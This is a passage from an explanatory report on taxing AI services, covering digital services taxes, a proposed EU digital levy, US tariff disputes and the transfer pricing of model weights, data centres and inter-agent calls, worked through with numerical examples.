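Paid inference falls outside both lists because the customer deals only with the model company, not with other users, and the model company isn't selling advertising. French law also excludes interfaces that mainly supply digital content, communications or payment services, and an AI-written itinerary is arguably digital content.

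Chatbot subscriptions are harder to classify in the UK, which taxes search engine revenue from both ads and subscriptions. Asking a chatbot about tomorrow's train strikes is much like using a search engine, but asking it to shorten a letter is not. Where revenue relates to both a listed service and something else, UK law requires a just and reasonable split. If a quarter of a subscriber's requests led to a web search, £5 of a £20 subscription might be taxable, and the tax would be 10 pence. A split by tokens could give a very different figure, because answering a question from ten web pages uses far more tokens than shortening a letter.

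France's digital services tax applies most clearly to AI companies that sell advertising, because it covers targeted ads wherever they appear. A chatbot company that sells ads would have to count its viewers in France, which it could do because people open the chatbot on their own devices.

The fee a cloud company earns for arranging model sales also resembles intermediation. In the marketplace version of the travel chain, the cloud company keeps a 10-euro fee when an American model company sells to an Irish orchestrator. France would still collect nothing, because neither the buyer nor the seller on that marketplace is French.

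### Repeated taxation in the travel chain

If France dropped its list and thresholds, taxed every sale of AI services at 3 percent, and traced all four sales in the travel chain to the traveller in Lyon, it would collect 6.90 euros on a 100-euro purchase, because the invoices total 230 euros. A 3 percent tax on the last sale alone would collect 3 euros. The difference comes from taxing the same inference several times. For example, France would tax the model company's 30 euros once as that company's revenue and three more times as part of the prices charged by the reseller, the orchestrator and the app company.

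The amount would also depend on how the companies organise themselves, although the traveller buys the same plan for the same price.

| Arrangement | Taxed invoices (euros) | Tax at 3% (euros) |
|---|---|---|
| Four separate companies, with a reseller | 230 | 6.90 |
| Four separate companies, with a marketplace | 210 | 6.30 |
| One group owns the model, the cloud and the orchestrator | 160 | 4.80 |
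| One company does everything | 100 | 3.00 |
| Four companies, but only the reseller and the model company pass the thresholds | 70 | 2.10 |

The group that owns the whole chain pays less than half the tax that four specialists pay, so the tax gives companies a reason to merge or to build their own models instead of buying access. Thresholds can reverse this effect by exempting small specialists while taxing their large suppliers.

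Companies may also try to recover the tax through their prices. If every seller in the first arrangement raised its price just enough to keep the same amount as before the tax, the model company would charge 30.93 euros (30 divided by 0.97). The reseller would then need to charge 42.19 euros, the orchestrator 64.12 and the app company 107.34. The traveller's price would rise by 7.34 euros, which is more than 6.90 because each company pays tax on the tax already included in its costs. French VAT on the increase would add another 1.47.

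The burden is even heavier when measured against profit. If the reseller makes 1 euro of profit on its 40 euros of sales, a tax of 1.20 euros exceeds that profit. Cole gives a similar example in which a French guesthouse finds a guest online. A travel agency earns 200 euros for the match and pays 25 to a search engine and 20 to an ad agency that targets people who looked but did not book. The ad agency pays 15 of its 20 euros to a social media company. The four companies' revenue adds up to 260 euros, so a 3 percent tax comes to 7.80. Their combined profit before the tax is 19.75 euros, so the tax takes about 39 percent of it. Cole assumed the profit margins, and higher margins would lower the percentage, but 60 euros would still be counted twice.

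Deducting the DST from taxable profit offsets only part of the tax. France allows the deduction, but at its 25 percent corporate tax rate, each euro of DST deducted saves at most 25 cents. An American company with little taxable profit in France saves less, and the United States generally does not let companies credit DSTs against their US income tax.

France could avoid part of the problem by taxing only sales whose direct buyer is in France. In the travel chain, only the app company's 100-euro sale would be taxed, at 3 euros. But if the app company moved from Germany to France, its 60-euro purchase from the orchestrator would also have a French buyer, and the total tax would rise to 4.80 euros. French app makers would pay more for AI than their German competitors do. VAT prevents this by letting the app maker deduct the tax on its purchases.

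The existing DSTs limit repeated taxation by covering few services. Hebous and colleagues explain that a broader tax on all automated or remote services would be harder to define, would become outdated sooner as technology changed, and would probably fall on many more business inputs. A short list also has drawbacks, because lawmakers have to draw a boundary between taxed and untaxed services, and the companies taxed tend to be foreign.

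Even a tax on a short list of services can apply more than once. Three of the four companies in Cole's guesthouse chain sell advertising, which is on the French list. Cole also notes that when French and Italian users make a deal, both countries may tax the marketplace's whole commission. If the traveller's app earned a 1-euro commission on an audio guide from an Italian company, and the app company were large enough to be taxed, France and Italy could each take 3 cents.

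*Why Europe's next long-term budget must fix its revenue model*, a Parliament Magazine op-ed in favour of an EU digital tax, cites an estimate that a broader 5 percent levy, covering e-commerce, digital advertising and cloud services, would raise 37.5 billion euros a year. Inference sold through a cloud company would probably count as a cloud service. If the levy applied to both the reseller's sale and the model company's, it would take 3.50 euros of the traveller's 100.

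### What the taxes raise

Bloomberg Tax's *Tech Companies Pay £944 Million in UK Digital Services Taxes* (2026) reports that UK receipts rose 17 percent in the 2025–26 tax year, from £808 million to £944 million. At the 2 percent tax rate, the latter figure corresponds to about £47 billion of taxed revenue.

Five European countries collected about $3.6 billion in digital services taxes in 2025 and $13.1 billion since 2020, according to *2026 Status of Key Digital Services Taxes* (2026) from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta.

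| Country | Rate | 2021 (million dollars) | 2025 (million dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 2% | 521 | 1,245 |
| France | 3% | 433 | 875 |
| Italy | 3% | 283 | 720 |
| Spain | 3% | 270 | 463 |
| Austria | 5% (advertising only) | 95 | 155 |

The French figures come from budget laws, so they are government forecasts rather than receipts. Part of the growth comes from a change in Italian law. Italy's receipts jumped in 2025, when it removed the threshold for revenue earned within the country.

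Hebous and colleagues find that digital services taxes raise less than 0.1 percent of tax revenue in most countries that have them. The taxes matter more to the few companies that pay them. In the UK tax's first year, 18 groups paid, and five of them paid about 90 percent of the total.

Adding inference to a national list would raise little at first. If 3 percent of Anthropic's 16.3 billion dollars of revenue in the first half of 2026 had counted as French (a hypothetical share), the French tax would have raised about 15 million dollars from it. The existing French tax raises roughly 440 million over the same period. AI revenue is growing much faster than advertising revenue, so inference may soon add proportionally more.

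### Who bears the cost

Governments present DSTs as a way to tax foreign companies' profits. If the companies raise their prices in response, users in the taxing country pay instead, and the DST works like a second consumption tax, but without VAT's credits.

Price lists suggest that companies pass digital services taxes on to their customers. Hebous and colleagues list Google ad surcharges of 5 percent in Austria, 3 percent in Spain and 2 percent in the UK, which match the tax rates there. Google adds 2.5 percent in Italy and 2 percent in France, although the tax rate in both countries is 3 percent. Amazon applies similar fees to sellers in the UK, France, Italy and Spain, and Meta charges advertisers "location fees".

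A surcharge doesn't prove that customers bear the whole tax, because a company could lower its base price at the same time. A 2025 study by Langenmayr and Muddasani compares Amazon's warehouse and delivery fees with the prices of individual products in the four countries. Hebous and colleagues report that it found substantial pass-through, first to sellers and then to shoppers. The products were physical goods, so the study shows how a platform passes on a DST but provides little evidence about software or AI.

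Before the tax took effect, a French impact assessment estimated that consumers would bear about 55 percent of the burden, businesses that use the platforms 40 percent and the large internet companies 5 percent. Consultants prepared that estimate for the CCIA, and it rests on assumptions about pricing, so it deserves less weight than the Amazon study.

Hebous and colleagues looked for effects of DSTs on trade using data on services imports between pairs of countries from 2005 to 2023. They made three comparisons at once: digital services with other services, countries that adopted a DST with countries that did not, and the years before adoption with the years after. Digital imports fell relative to other imports in the countries that adopted a DST, and the fall was statistically significant. They take this as a sign that DSTs make imported digital services more expensive for users, though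 they call the evidence suggestive and say it does not cleanly identify who pays.

One reason for caution about the result is that its data on digital services cover telecommunications, computer and information services. This category includes cloud computing, which DSTs mostly leave untaxed, while trade statistics normally record advertising under other business services. Another reason is that most of the European taxes began between 2019 and 2021, when the pandemic was changing how people used digital services, perhaps differently in each country.

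Economic theory gives a reason to expect more pass-through for AI than for advertising. A seller's profit under a revenue tax at rate t is (1 − t)pq − cq, where p is the price, q the quantity and c the running cost per unit. This equals (1 − t)(p − c/(1 − t))q, so the tax affects the seller's price as if it raised the running cost from c to c/(1 − t). When c is close to zero, as for showing one more ad, the tax hardly changes the price. Kind and Schjelderup reach a similar result for platforms with negligible operating costs, although Hebous and colleagues note that it may not hold once platforms compete.

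If the chips and electricity needed to serve the travel request cost the model company 8 euros, a 3 percent revenue tax acts like an increase in that cost to 8.25 euros. The reseller's main cost is the 30 euros it pays for access, so for the reseller the tax acts like an increase to 30.93 euros. Companies that resell AI at thin margins would therefore be under the most pressure to raise prices, and their customers are often businesses with customers of their own.

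### The case for taxing in the user's country and the US objection

Governments tax digital companies by user location because income tax leaves a foreign company's profits untaxed where it has customers but no office. Several governments, including the UK's, introduced their digital services taxes as temporary measures, to apply until a global agreement closed this gap. Supporters also argue that a country has a claim to part of the profit because its users help create the value. People who post, review and click produce the audience and data that a platform sells to advertisers.

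The argument from users' contributions fits free chatbots better than paid business services. People who use a free chatbot may supply conversations that the company trains on, and they may also see ads. A French manufacturer that pays for inference under a business contract usually keeps its data out of training, so it contributes no more than the buyer of any imported machine. For paid inference, the stronger argument is that the purchase lowers the manufacturer's French income tax while the seller pays no French income tax on the sale.

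American critics answer that DSTs discriminate in practice. The laws apply to companies of any nationality, but their high revenue thresholds and short lists of taxed services catch mostly American groups. The concentration of UK receipts supports the complaint, and some tax scholars call DSTs "tariff-like" for this reason. The CCIA also argues that DSTs erode the US tax base. A company can generally deduct a DST as a business cost, so a dollar paid to France can lower its US corporate tax by up to 21 cents.

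Cole makes the more principled objection that countries with DSTs collect tax on both their exports and their imports. They tax their own exporters' profits where the work is done, and tax digital services, which they mostly import, where the customer is. Cole would rather have them tax digital consumption through VAT, and asks the United States to soften its own discriminatory taxes on cross-border services in return. VAT would avoid the repeated taxation but not reach the supplier's profit, which DST supporters want to tax. The evidence on prices weakens the supporters' position more, because a DST that customers pay doesn't reach that profit either.

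### Tariff threats and the stalled global deal

The United States has treated DSTs as a trade issue from the start. In July 2019 the Office of the US Trade Representative began investigating the French tax under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices. In December it concluded that the tax discriminated against American companies and proposed duties of up to 100 percent on about 2.4 billion dollars of French goods, including sparkling wine, cheese and handbags. In 2020 it opened investigations of ten more trading partners, among them the UK, Italy, India and the EU.

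Amount A was supposed to end the dispute. In October 2021 Austria, France, Italy, Spain and the UK agreed to withdraw their DSTs once it took effect, and the United States dropped its planned tariffs. For the convention implementing Amount A to take effect, at least 30 countries holding 600 of 999 points had to ratify it. Each country's points depend mainly on how many of the largest groups have their headquarters there. The United States has 486, so the others cannot reach 600 without it. In January 2025 President Trump declared that the global tax deal had no force in the United States, and a month later he ordered officials to consider renewing the Section 301 investigations.

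Hebous and colleagues describe Amount A as "in limbo". Even if it took effect, it would cover fewer than 100 groups and less than 2 percent of global profits. United Nations negotiators are working on a separate protocol on cross-border services, with a draft due in 2027. They still disagree about whether a country should tax each payment, as a withholding tax does, or a share of the seller's net profit.

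Some governments have given way to US pressure. Canada passed a 3 percent DST in 2024 that applied to revenue from 2022 onward, with the first payments due on 30 June 2025. Trump broke off trade talks over the tax on 27 June, and two days later Canada announced that it would withdraw it. India had abolished the last of its two digital levies that April. Hebous and colleagues report that, in more recent trade agreements, partner countries have promised the United States not to impose DSTs that discriminate against American companies "in law or in fact".

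The words "in fact" would matter for a tax on AI. A levy on inference with a threshold of several hundred million euros would mostly catch American model and cloud companies, even if the law treated all nationalities equally. A country bound by such a clause could therefore break the agreement by imposing the levy.

The UK, France, Italy, Spain and Austria have kept their digital services taxes. *Tech lobby CCIA urges EU leaders to reject a 3% digital services tax* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Trump threatened 100 percent tariffs on any country that taxes American technology firms. A European Commission spokesperson replied that such taxes apply to all large companies.

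### The proposed EU levy

On 21 November 2026, five months after that threat, António Costa, who chairs the meetings of EU leaders, put a 3 percent digital levy into a new draft of the EU's 2028–2034 budget. The European Parliament had proposed a levy on large digital companies as one of several new sources of revenue, but a negotiating draft of 11 June 2026 left it out, according to eucrim's *Deliberations on the New EU Long-Term Budget*. Costa's levy revives a plan that the Commission first proposed in 2018 and that member states never agreed on. It would replace CORE, a broader levy on company revenue that European businesses had opposed.

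Hürriyet Daily News' *EU proposes tax on Big Tech, 200 billion euro cuts* quotes the draft EU tax as covering revenue from "online advertising, digital intermediation services and user-generated data". A company would pay if its worldwide revenue exceeds 750 million euros and its digital revenue in the EU reaches 50 million. The worldwide test counts all revenue, while the French test counts only revenue from listed services. A large model company would therefore meet the EU's worldwide threshold on inference sales alone, and would owe the tax once its EU revenue from advertising, intermediation and user data reached 50 million euros.

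The levy would still not apply to the inference itself. Under the draft, API sales and chatbot subscriptions fall outside all three categories, but ads in a chatbot are covered. Commissions on a marketplace for models or agents would probably count as intermediation. The data category covers revenue from selling data, so it would apply to a company that trains its own model on users' conversations only if the company sold that data to others. These boundaries could change, because the draft describes the levy in a few lines and a directive would have to define the services.

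The money would go straight into the EU budget, so location errors would be less serious than under national taxes. If a company recorded a French user as being in Luxembourg, the EU would receive the same amount. For the EU levy, the company would only need to know whether the user is in the EU, although national DSTs would still require the country. Stanciuc reports that the levy would come on top of the taxes in France, Italy and Spain, so a company could pay 6 percent on the same ad.

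Estimates of the tax's yield range from about 5 billion to 5.9 billion euros a year. Euronews (2026) reported in May that the Commission based the lower figure on 2024 receipts in Spain, France and Italy. The higher figure comes from an internal Commission document and implies about 197 billion euros of taxable revenue at a 3 percent rate. The 5 percent levy that includes cloud services and e-commerce would need a base of 750 billion euros to raise the estimated 37.5 billion. Most of the extra money would therefore have to come from widening the list of taxed activities, which leads to repeated taxation.

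CCIA Europe, the association's Brussels branch, urged leaders to reject the levy. Peters (2026), in *Digital Services Tax*, sets out CCIA Europe's argument that the tax would fall mainly on American companies, raise costs for European sellers and app developers, and also apply to European retailers and media groups that depend on advertising. Costa denied that the levy was aimed at any company or country.

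Leaders discussed the draft at a special summit that began on 26 November. After the first day, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said the digital tax had "broad support", according to The Brussels Times' *EU budget talks eye digital tax amid Ukraine aid and tough cuts* (2026). But the summit ended without a budget deal, and Euronews' *What now for the EU budget after a chaotic, inconclusive summit?* (2026) doubted that leaders would reach one by the end of the year. Rudl writes in *In welche Richtung die Digitalsteuer gehen kann* (2026) that Germany no longer seems to be holding the tax back, and that Trump's political weakness has made the new attempt possible.

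Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, has vowed to oppose it. Its EU affairs minister, Thomas Byrne, said that damaging businesses' ability to compete and employ people would be "self-defeating", according to Euronews' *EU budget talks* (2026). One country can block it, because EU rules on both taxes and new budget revenue require unanimity.

The levy had not become law by 4 December. According to EconoTimes' *EU Budget Talks Revive Proposed 3% Digital Levy for 2028-2034* (2026), Costa's plan would bring the directive back to the Council, where national ministers meet, in 2027. Leaders are due to discuss the wider budget again at their December meeting.

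## Transfer pricing: where the profit from AI models is reported

Knowing where a company's users are may be enough to calculate a digital services tax, but not income tax. A country whose residents bring in plenty of revenue may still have little profit to tax. In its quarterly report to 31 March 2026, Meta, the owner of Facebook, breaks down its revenue by both user location and customer address. Yet it has been in dispute with the IRS since 2016 over how to divide its profit from outside North America between the US parent company and its Irish subsidiary.

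Large groups sell through subsidiaries, which charge one another for goods, services and rights. Transfer pricing is the setting and checking of those charges. Most countries apply the arm's-length standard, under which companies in a group should charge each other what unrelated companies would have agreed. The four sellers in the travel chain are unrelated, so they set their prices by bargaining. If one group owned all four, tax authorities would have to check whether 30, 40 and 60 euros were arm's-length prices.

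### A French distributor that keeps 3 percent

A US group's French subsidiary sells 100 euros of inference to French businesses. It keeps 3 euros and pays 97 to an Irish affiliate that owns the model. In this simplified example, the French company has no other costs, and the Irish company spends 57 euros on computing and research. France taxes the French company's 3 euros of profit at 25 percent and collects 75 cents. Ireland taxes the Irish company's 40 euros of profit at the 15 percent rate for large groups and collects 6 euros.

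Nobody disputes that the 100 euros of revenue arise in France, but France taxes only 3 of the 43 euros of profit. If the French company paid 90 euros instead of 97, and customers still paid the same price for the same service, France would collect 2.50 euros in tax and Ireland 4.95. The group's total tax would rise from 6.75 euros to 7.45.

Services between related companies are hard to price because reliable comparisons are often scarce, and Hebous and colleagues cite research showing that groups shift profit through such payments. Market countries can still collect substantial tax, though. Meta paid 884 million dollars of income tax in Brazil and 652 million in India in 2025, against 567 million in Ireland, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Meta Platforms Reveals First Foreign Corporate Tax Bills* (2026). These payments may relate to the profits of other years.

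### Methods for setting the price

Three common methods can give three different answers for the French distributor.

The comparable uncontrolled transaction method uses a price that unrelated companies agreed for similar rights on similar terms. If an independent reseller paid the group 84 euros for every 100 euros of sales, the French company should pay the same.

The comparable profits method bases the profit of the company with the simpler job on what independent companies earn for similar work. If independent distributors make 3 percent on sales, the French company keeps 3 euros of profit on 100 euros of sales, and the rest of the profit goes to the owner of the model.

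A residual profit split first gives each company a normal return for its ordinary work, say 3 euros for the French company and 10 for the Irish one. That leaves 30 of the 43 euros of profit. If French engineers contributed a tenth of what makes the product special, for example by adapting it to French law, the French company also gets a tenth of that remainder, or 3 euros.

| Method | Profit in France (euros) | Profit in Ireland (euros) | French tax (euros) |
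|---|---|---|---|
| Comparable profits | 3 | 40 | 0.75 |
| Residual profit split | 6 | 37 | 1.50 |
| Comparable uncontrolled transaction | 16 | 27 | 4.00 |

US rules require whichever method gives the most reliable result on the facts, with no fixed ranking. Reliability depends mainly on how similar the comparisons are and how good the data is. The 84-euro price is roughly what Anthropic received per 100 euros of sales through its cloud partners in 2025, when they kept around 16 percent. A French inspector could cite that figure. The group would answer that Amazon and Google bring their own customers and cloud platforms, while the French subsidiary provides only a sales office.

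### Who is entitled to the profit from a model

The Irish affiliate receives most of the profit because it owns the weights. Under the OECD's transfer pricing guidelines, which many countries follow, legal ownership of an intangible such as the weights does not by itself entitle a company to keep the profit from it. The division of profit also depends on which companies develop, enhance, maintain, protect and exploit the intangible, and which ones control the risks.

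Developing a model includes choosing the data and running the training, which researchers do. Enhancement includes later rounds of training, and maintenance includes fixing faults that users find. A security team protects the weights from theft, and sales and product staff handle their commercial exploitation. If the Irish company employs twelve lawyers and accountants and has only paid for the training, it has done almost none of this work. Under the OECD's approach, a company that supplies money without controlling the financial risk should earn no more than a risk-free return. If the company supplied 1 billion euros and the risk-free rate is 3 percent, it should earn no more than 30 million euros a year, even if the model earns 2 billion.

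US rules give more weight to the contract than the OECD test does. In the Tax Court case *Facebook, Inc. & Subsidiaries v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2025), the IRS argued that Facebook's Irish subsidiary could not have carried the risk because it had few staff and little capital when it agreed to help pay for new technology. Judge Pugh considered this irrelevant, because the subsidiary had committed itself to paying and the IRS had not argued that the deal lacked economic substance. A group could therefore satisfy the US rules with an arrangement that fails the OECD test, and if the researchers worked in London, Britain could claim profit that the United States accepts as Irish.

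### Five disputes with the IRS

Each of the five leading American cases concerns an intangible that one company in a group made available to another, but none is about an AI model.

| Case and tax years | Intangible | Company's position | IRS's position | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2005–2006 | Website technology, brand and customer data for Europe | Comparable transactions: 254.5 million dollars | Discounted cash flow: about 3.5 billion | Tax Court largely sided with Amazon in 2017; Ninth Circuit agreed in 2019 |
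| Medtronic, 2005–2006 | Patents and know-how for medical implants | Comparable licence | Comparable profits: about 1.4 billion more tax | Eighth Circuit set aside two Tax Court rulings, the second in September 2025, and sent the case back |
| Coca-Cola, 2007–2009 | Brands and drink formulas | Formula agreed in 1996 | Comparable profits: about 9 billion more US income | Tax Court sided with the IRS in 2020; appeal argued in June 2026, no ruling reported |
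| Facebook, 2010 | Technology, user relationships and brand outside the US and Canada | 6.3 billion, from a mix of methods | Income method: 19.9 billion | Tax Court used the income method with other inputs in 2025; appeal possible once it fixes the tax |
| 3M, 2006 | Intellectual property used in Brazil | 5.1 million, the most Brazil allowed | Nearly 24 million more income | Eighth Circuit ruled for 3M in October 2025, reversing the Tax Court |

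The amounts in the table aren't directly comparable. Those for Amazon and Facebook are prices for rights, those for Coca-Cola and 3M are income, and the Medtronic figure is tax.

### The search for a comparable licence

Medtronic's subsidiary in Puerto Rico made pacemakers and other implants using its parent's technology. Medtronic based the royalty on a licence it had granted to a competitor, Pacesetter, to settle a patent dispute. The IRS instead compared the subsidiary's profit with that of independent manufacturers, which left far more profit with the US parent. The Tax Court adjusted the Pacesetter royalty in 2016 and, after the appeals court sent the case back, designed its own method in 2022. In September 2025, almost twenty years after the tax years in dispute, the appeals court rejected the Pacesetter licence as a comparison, set aside the new method and told the Tax Court to reconsider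 the IRS's profit comparison.

AI companies will have trouble finding even one licence as close as Pacesetter's. Owners of the best models seldom let outsiders hold the weights, and when they do, the recipient is usually a cloud company that may also invest in the owner and sell it computing. The owner might accept a low royalty in such a deal in exchange for cheap computing. Some companies let anyone download their weights for free, as Meta has done with its Llama models, but that is poor evidence of what a licence for a secret model would cost.

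The comparable profits method needs comparisons only for the ordinary work, so it avoids the search for a comparable licence. Coca-Cola's foreign affiliates, called supply points, made concentrate and sold it to bottlers. Bloomberg Tax's *Do Investors Understand the Stakes of Coca-Cola's $18B Tax Case?* describes a settlement for earlier years under which each supply point kept profit equal to 10 percent of its sales and split the rest equally with the US parent. A supply point with sales of 100 dollars and costs of 20 would keep 45 dollars of the 80-dollar profit.

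The IRS abandoned this formula for seven supply points and compared their profits with those of independent Coca-Cola bottlers, according to Thomson Reuters' *11th Circuit weighs Coca-Cola, IRS clash over transfer pricing methodology change-up*. If the bottlers' results implied a profit of 8 dollars for a supply point, the other 72 would go to the United States. The government argues that the supply points paid too little for the brands and drink formulas. It told the appeals court that "legal entitlement to a perpetual windfall is not a real thing," according to Bloomberg Tax's *Coca-Cola's Brand Pricing for Offshore Affiliates Knocked by IRS* (2025).

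Coca-Cola mainly argues that the IRS treated it unfairly. Its lawyer told the court in June 2026 that the IRS had left the formula alone through a decade of audits, then changed it without notice for seven of the 18 supply points while still applying it to the other 11. The government's lawyer answered that the law requires no notice and that the 1996 agreement protected Coca-Cola only from penalties. Several judges asked about notice, but they also pressed Coca-Cola on why the record contained so little about the differences between the two groups of supply points.

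If the Tax Court's ruling survives, a foreign affiliate that runs inference on a model owned in the United States could be treated like one of Coca-Cola's supply points. The IRS could compare the affiliate with independent hosting companies and assign any profit above what they earn to the American owner. A group that sets its transfer pricing method while it is small also takes a risk by leaving it unchanged. The tax shortfall for Coca-Cola's three years was about 2.7 billion dollars. The company has since paid 6 billion including interest and could owe another 14 billion, according to Bloomberg Tax's *DOJ Urges Coca-Cola Court Against Relying on 3M Tax Dispute Win* (2026). AI revenue is growing much faster than soft drink sales, so the shortfall from a wrong method would grow faster too.

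### Buying into a model and paying for the next one

A group can avoid a yearly royalty through cost sharing. The US parent and an Irish affiliate agree to share the cost of developing new technology in proportion to the benefits each expects, and each then owns the rights in its own territory. If training new models costs 1 billion dollars a year and the Irish affiliate expects 40 percent of the benefits, it pays 400 million dollars. It also has to pay the parent for existing technology, a charge known as a buy-in. The size of this payment was the main dispute in both the Amazon and Facebook cases.

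Amazon valued its website technology, trademarks and customer lists separately, using comparable transactions. The IRS treated the deal as if Amazon had sold a whole European business and valued the expected cash flows without an end date. The Tax Court found this unreasonable, partly because the cash flows would come increasingly from future technology that the Luxembourg affiliate would help pay for. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit decided that, under the rules then in force, the buy-in did not have to cover assets such as an experienced workforce and the prospect of growth.

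A set of model weights may lose most of its commercial value within a year or two, when something better replaces it, but the people, data and methods that allow the company to train the replacement last longer. A buy-in payment covering only the current weights could therefore be small even for a company with excellent prospects. Amazon's court victory over the IRS is a weak precedent for such a small payment, because the IRS rewrote the cost-sharing rules from 2009, and in 2017 Congress added workforce and goodwill to the statutory definition of intangible property.

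Facebook was the first case under the 2009 rules, which include the income method. This method starts with all the profit the affiliate expects to make in its territory, then deducts a market return for the affiliate's selling and other work and for its share of development costs. The affiliate pays the remainder to the parent as the buy-in.

In a simplified example for an AI model, the Irish affiliate expects 500 million dollars a year for three years from sales outside the United States, before development costs. Subtracting 50 million a year as a normal return on its sales work and 300 million a year for its share of developing new versions leaves 150 million a year. That income is worth 328 million today at a discount rate of 17.7 percent, the rate the Tax Court used for Facebook's foreign business. At about 11.4 percent, the cost of equity estimated by the IRS's expert, it would be worth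 364 million.

So over a short life the discount rate changes the buy-in by only 11 percent. The profit forecast matters much more. If the affiliate should have expected 1 billion dollars a year instead of 500 million, the buy-in at a 17.7 percent discount rate would be 1.42 billion. The cost of building the model does not enter the calculation, because a buyer pays for what the weights will earn. A company could spend 1 billion dollars on training and own weights worth very little if a competitor released a better model the next month.

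The Tax Court accepted the income method and upheld the 2009 rules, but it replaced several of the IRS's inputs. It excluded 1.9 billion dollars of projected revenue from outside Facebook's advertising and virtual-currency business because the forecast was not a probability-weighted average. Meta reports that the resulting value was 7.79 billion dollars, which is 1.48 billion more than the company had used but only about a ninth of the way from the company's figure to the IRS's. The exclusion could matter to AI companies, because their plans also mix products they already sell with ones they hope to invent.

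The two sides also disagreed about what the Irish company should earn for selling ads. Meta started from the 30 percent commission it paid independent resellers and arrived at 21.3 percent of revenue. The IRS's expert proposed costs plus 8 percent, a rate taken from contracts between Facebook's own companies. The court rejected both because the resellers served selected large advertisers in less important markets, and contracts within the group were not evidence of what outsiders would pay. It chose costs plus 13.9 percent, the median for five independent advertising and marketing companies. An AI group that relied on the share that cloud partners keep would probably face the same objection as Meta.

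Meta also argued that no independent investor would accept a deal that gives the other side any expected profit above a market return. The income method has that effect, but the court found the method a reasonable way to apply the statute. A group can still gain when a project does better than forecast. US law therefore requires the income from transferring or licensing an intangible to be "commensurate with the income" the intangible produces, and the rules let the IRS make periodic adjustments in later years when actual profits are far above the forecast.

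Those adjustments are now the subject of a second case. In September 2025 the IRS asked Meta for another $15.89 billion in tax for 2017 to 2019, mostly over the same transfer of rights. Meta says the first ruling bars the adjustments and that they violate the arm's-length standard, according to TaxProf Blog's *Meta Contests $16 Billion in Deficiencies in U.S. Tax Court* (2025). *Meta Says IRS Seeks 'Do-Over' Of Facebook Case* (Moses, 2026) reports that Meta has called them a "do-over". The IRS replied that Meta was recycling arguments the Ninth Circuit had already rejected, according to Law360's *IRS Defends Regs In Meta's Fight Against $16B Tax Bill*.

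The outcome may matter more for model weights than the first case did. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 400 times its revenue for all of 2023. If a company with that growth had sold its foreign rights in 2023 on an honest forecast, the price would almost certainly look far too low today. The IRS's position would let it adjust that price in hindsight, while Meta's would not. The statute's wording supports the IRS, but Meta has a fair point that unrelated companies can't usually reprice a sale years later.

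### When a country limits the payment

3M's Brazilian subsidiary paid $5.1 million in 2006 to use the group's intellectual property. Brazilian law capped the royalties a subsidiary could pay to a foreign controlling company, according to Orbitax's *U.S. Court of Appeals Holds Transfer Pricing Rules May Not be Used*. The IRS taxed 3M as if it had received nearly $24 million more, and a closely divided Tax Court agreed.

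The Eighth Circuit reversed that ruling in October 2025. It held that the IRS could not assign income to a parent company when foreign law prohibited the subsidiary from paying it, according to Current Federal Tax Developments' *Eighth Circuit Reverses Tax Court in 3M* (2025). The court applied the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in Loper Bright, which required judges to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to agencies. The Eighth Circuit's *3M Company v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2025) lists the Silicon Valley Tax Directors Group among the organisations that filed briefs for 3M.

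This ruling may let a country with many users tax more of the profit. If French law capped the distributor's payment at 80 euros, France would tax 20 euros instead of 3. Under the Eighth Circuit's reasoning, the IRS could not then tax an American owner of the model on the 17-euro difference. A treaty or EU law might forbid such a cap, and the model's owner might refuse to supply the country. The law could also change, because the same regulation is being challenged in Coca-Cola's appeal to the Eleventh Circuit, and a ruling for the IRS there could bring the question to the Supreme Court (EY, 2026).

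### What a data centre company should earn

The model in the travel example runs in Norway at a cost of 8 euros. If a Norwegian subsidiary of the model company owns the data centre and earns 10 percent on its costs, it charges 8.80 euros, and Norway can tax the 80 cents of profit.

The Tax Court also used a rate of 10 percent for data-centre services in the Facebook case. The IRS's expert took the rate from a hosting contract within the Facebook group, and the court adopted it because neither side had spent time on it, so it is poor evidence of what a court would decide if the parties argued the point. India's proposed safe harbour is higher, at 15 percent.

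The argument for paying the data centre company a modest fee is that it does a standard job. Its affiliate chooses which model to run, finds the customers and commits to pay for the computers whether or not they are used. If the model fails, the data centre company still gets its fee. Unlike model weights, this work also has prices set between unrelated companies, because model owners pay outside cloud companies for storage and computing, as Plowgian and colleagues describe.

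The best argument for a higher return is the amount of money a data centre ties up. Suppose the Norwegian company has invested 1 billion euros in buildings and chips and has yearly costs of 300 million, including 200 million of depreciation. A 10 percent mark-up on those costs gives it a profit of 30 million euros, or 3 percent of its investment. An independent investor could earn about that much from safe bonds. A return of 8 percent would be 80 million euros, which requires a mark-up of almost 27 percent. At Norway's 22 percent tax rate, the government would collect 17.6 million euros instead of 6.6 million.

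Norway could add that suitable sites, power connections and advanced chips are scarce, so a company that had secured them could charge unrelated customers a premium. The group would reply that its purchasing team in California secured the chips. Cheap electricity is a weaker basis for a claim if many hosts in Norway have it, because competition would force an independent host to pass most of the saving on to customers.

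The fee should also depend on who bears the risk that the chips will be out of date before the data centre company has recovered their cost. The affiliate bears that risk if it has promised to use the chips for five years, but if it can leave with 30 days' notice, the data centre company bears it and should earn more.

Even the higher mark-up would give Norway only about 2.10 euros of profit to tax on the travel request. To claim a share of the profit on the model itself, the Norwegian company would have to do more than run it, for example by employing engineers who develop cheaper ways to run it.

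### Agents that call each other inside a group

Section 482, the US transfer pricing law, applies to organisations, trades and businesses under common control, so it can apply to the companies that run software agents but not to the agents themselves. When an agent run by a German subsidiary calls one run by a Polish subsidiary of the same group, the Polish company is doing work for the German one. Under the OECD's approach, the Polish company should charge for that work if an independent company in the German subsidiary's position would have paid for it or done it itself. Calls between two agents of the same company normally need no price, unless the company has taxable branches in different countries.

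Companies whose agents call each other many times don't need to price each call separately. If the German agent asks the Polish one to check 40,000 documents a month at a cost of 2 cents each, the two companies can sign one contract for the year, count the calls from the log and charge the monthly cost of 800 euros plus a markup. At 5 percent, which the OECD accepts for routine support services, the monthly bill is 840 euros.

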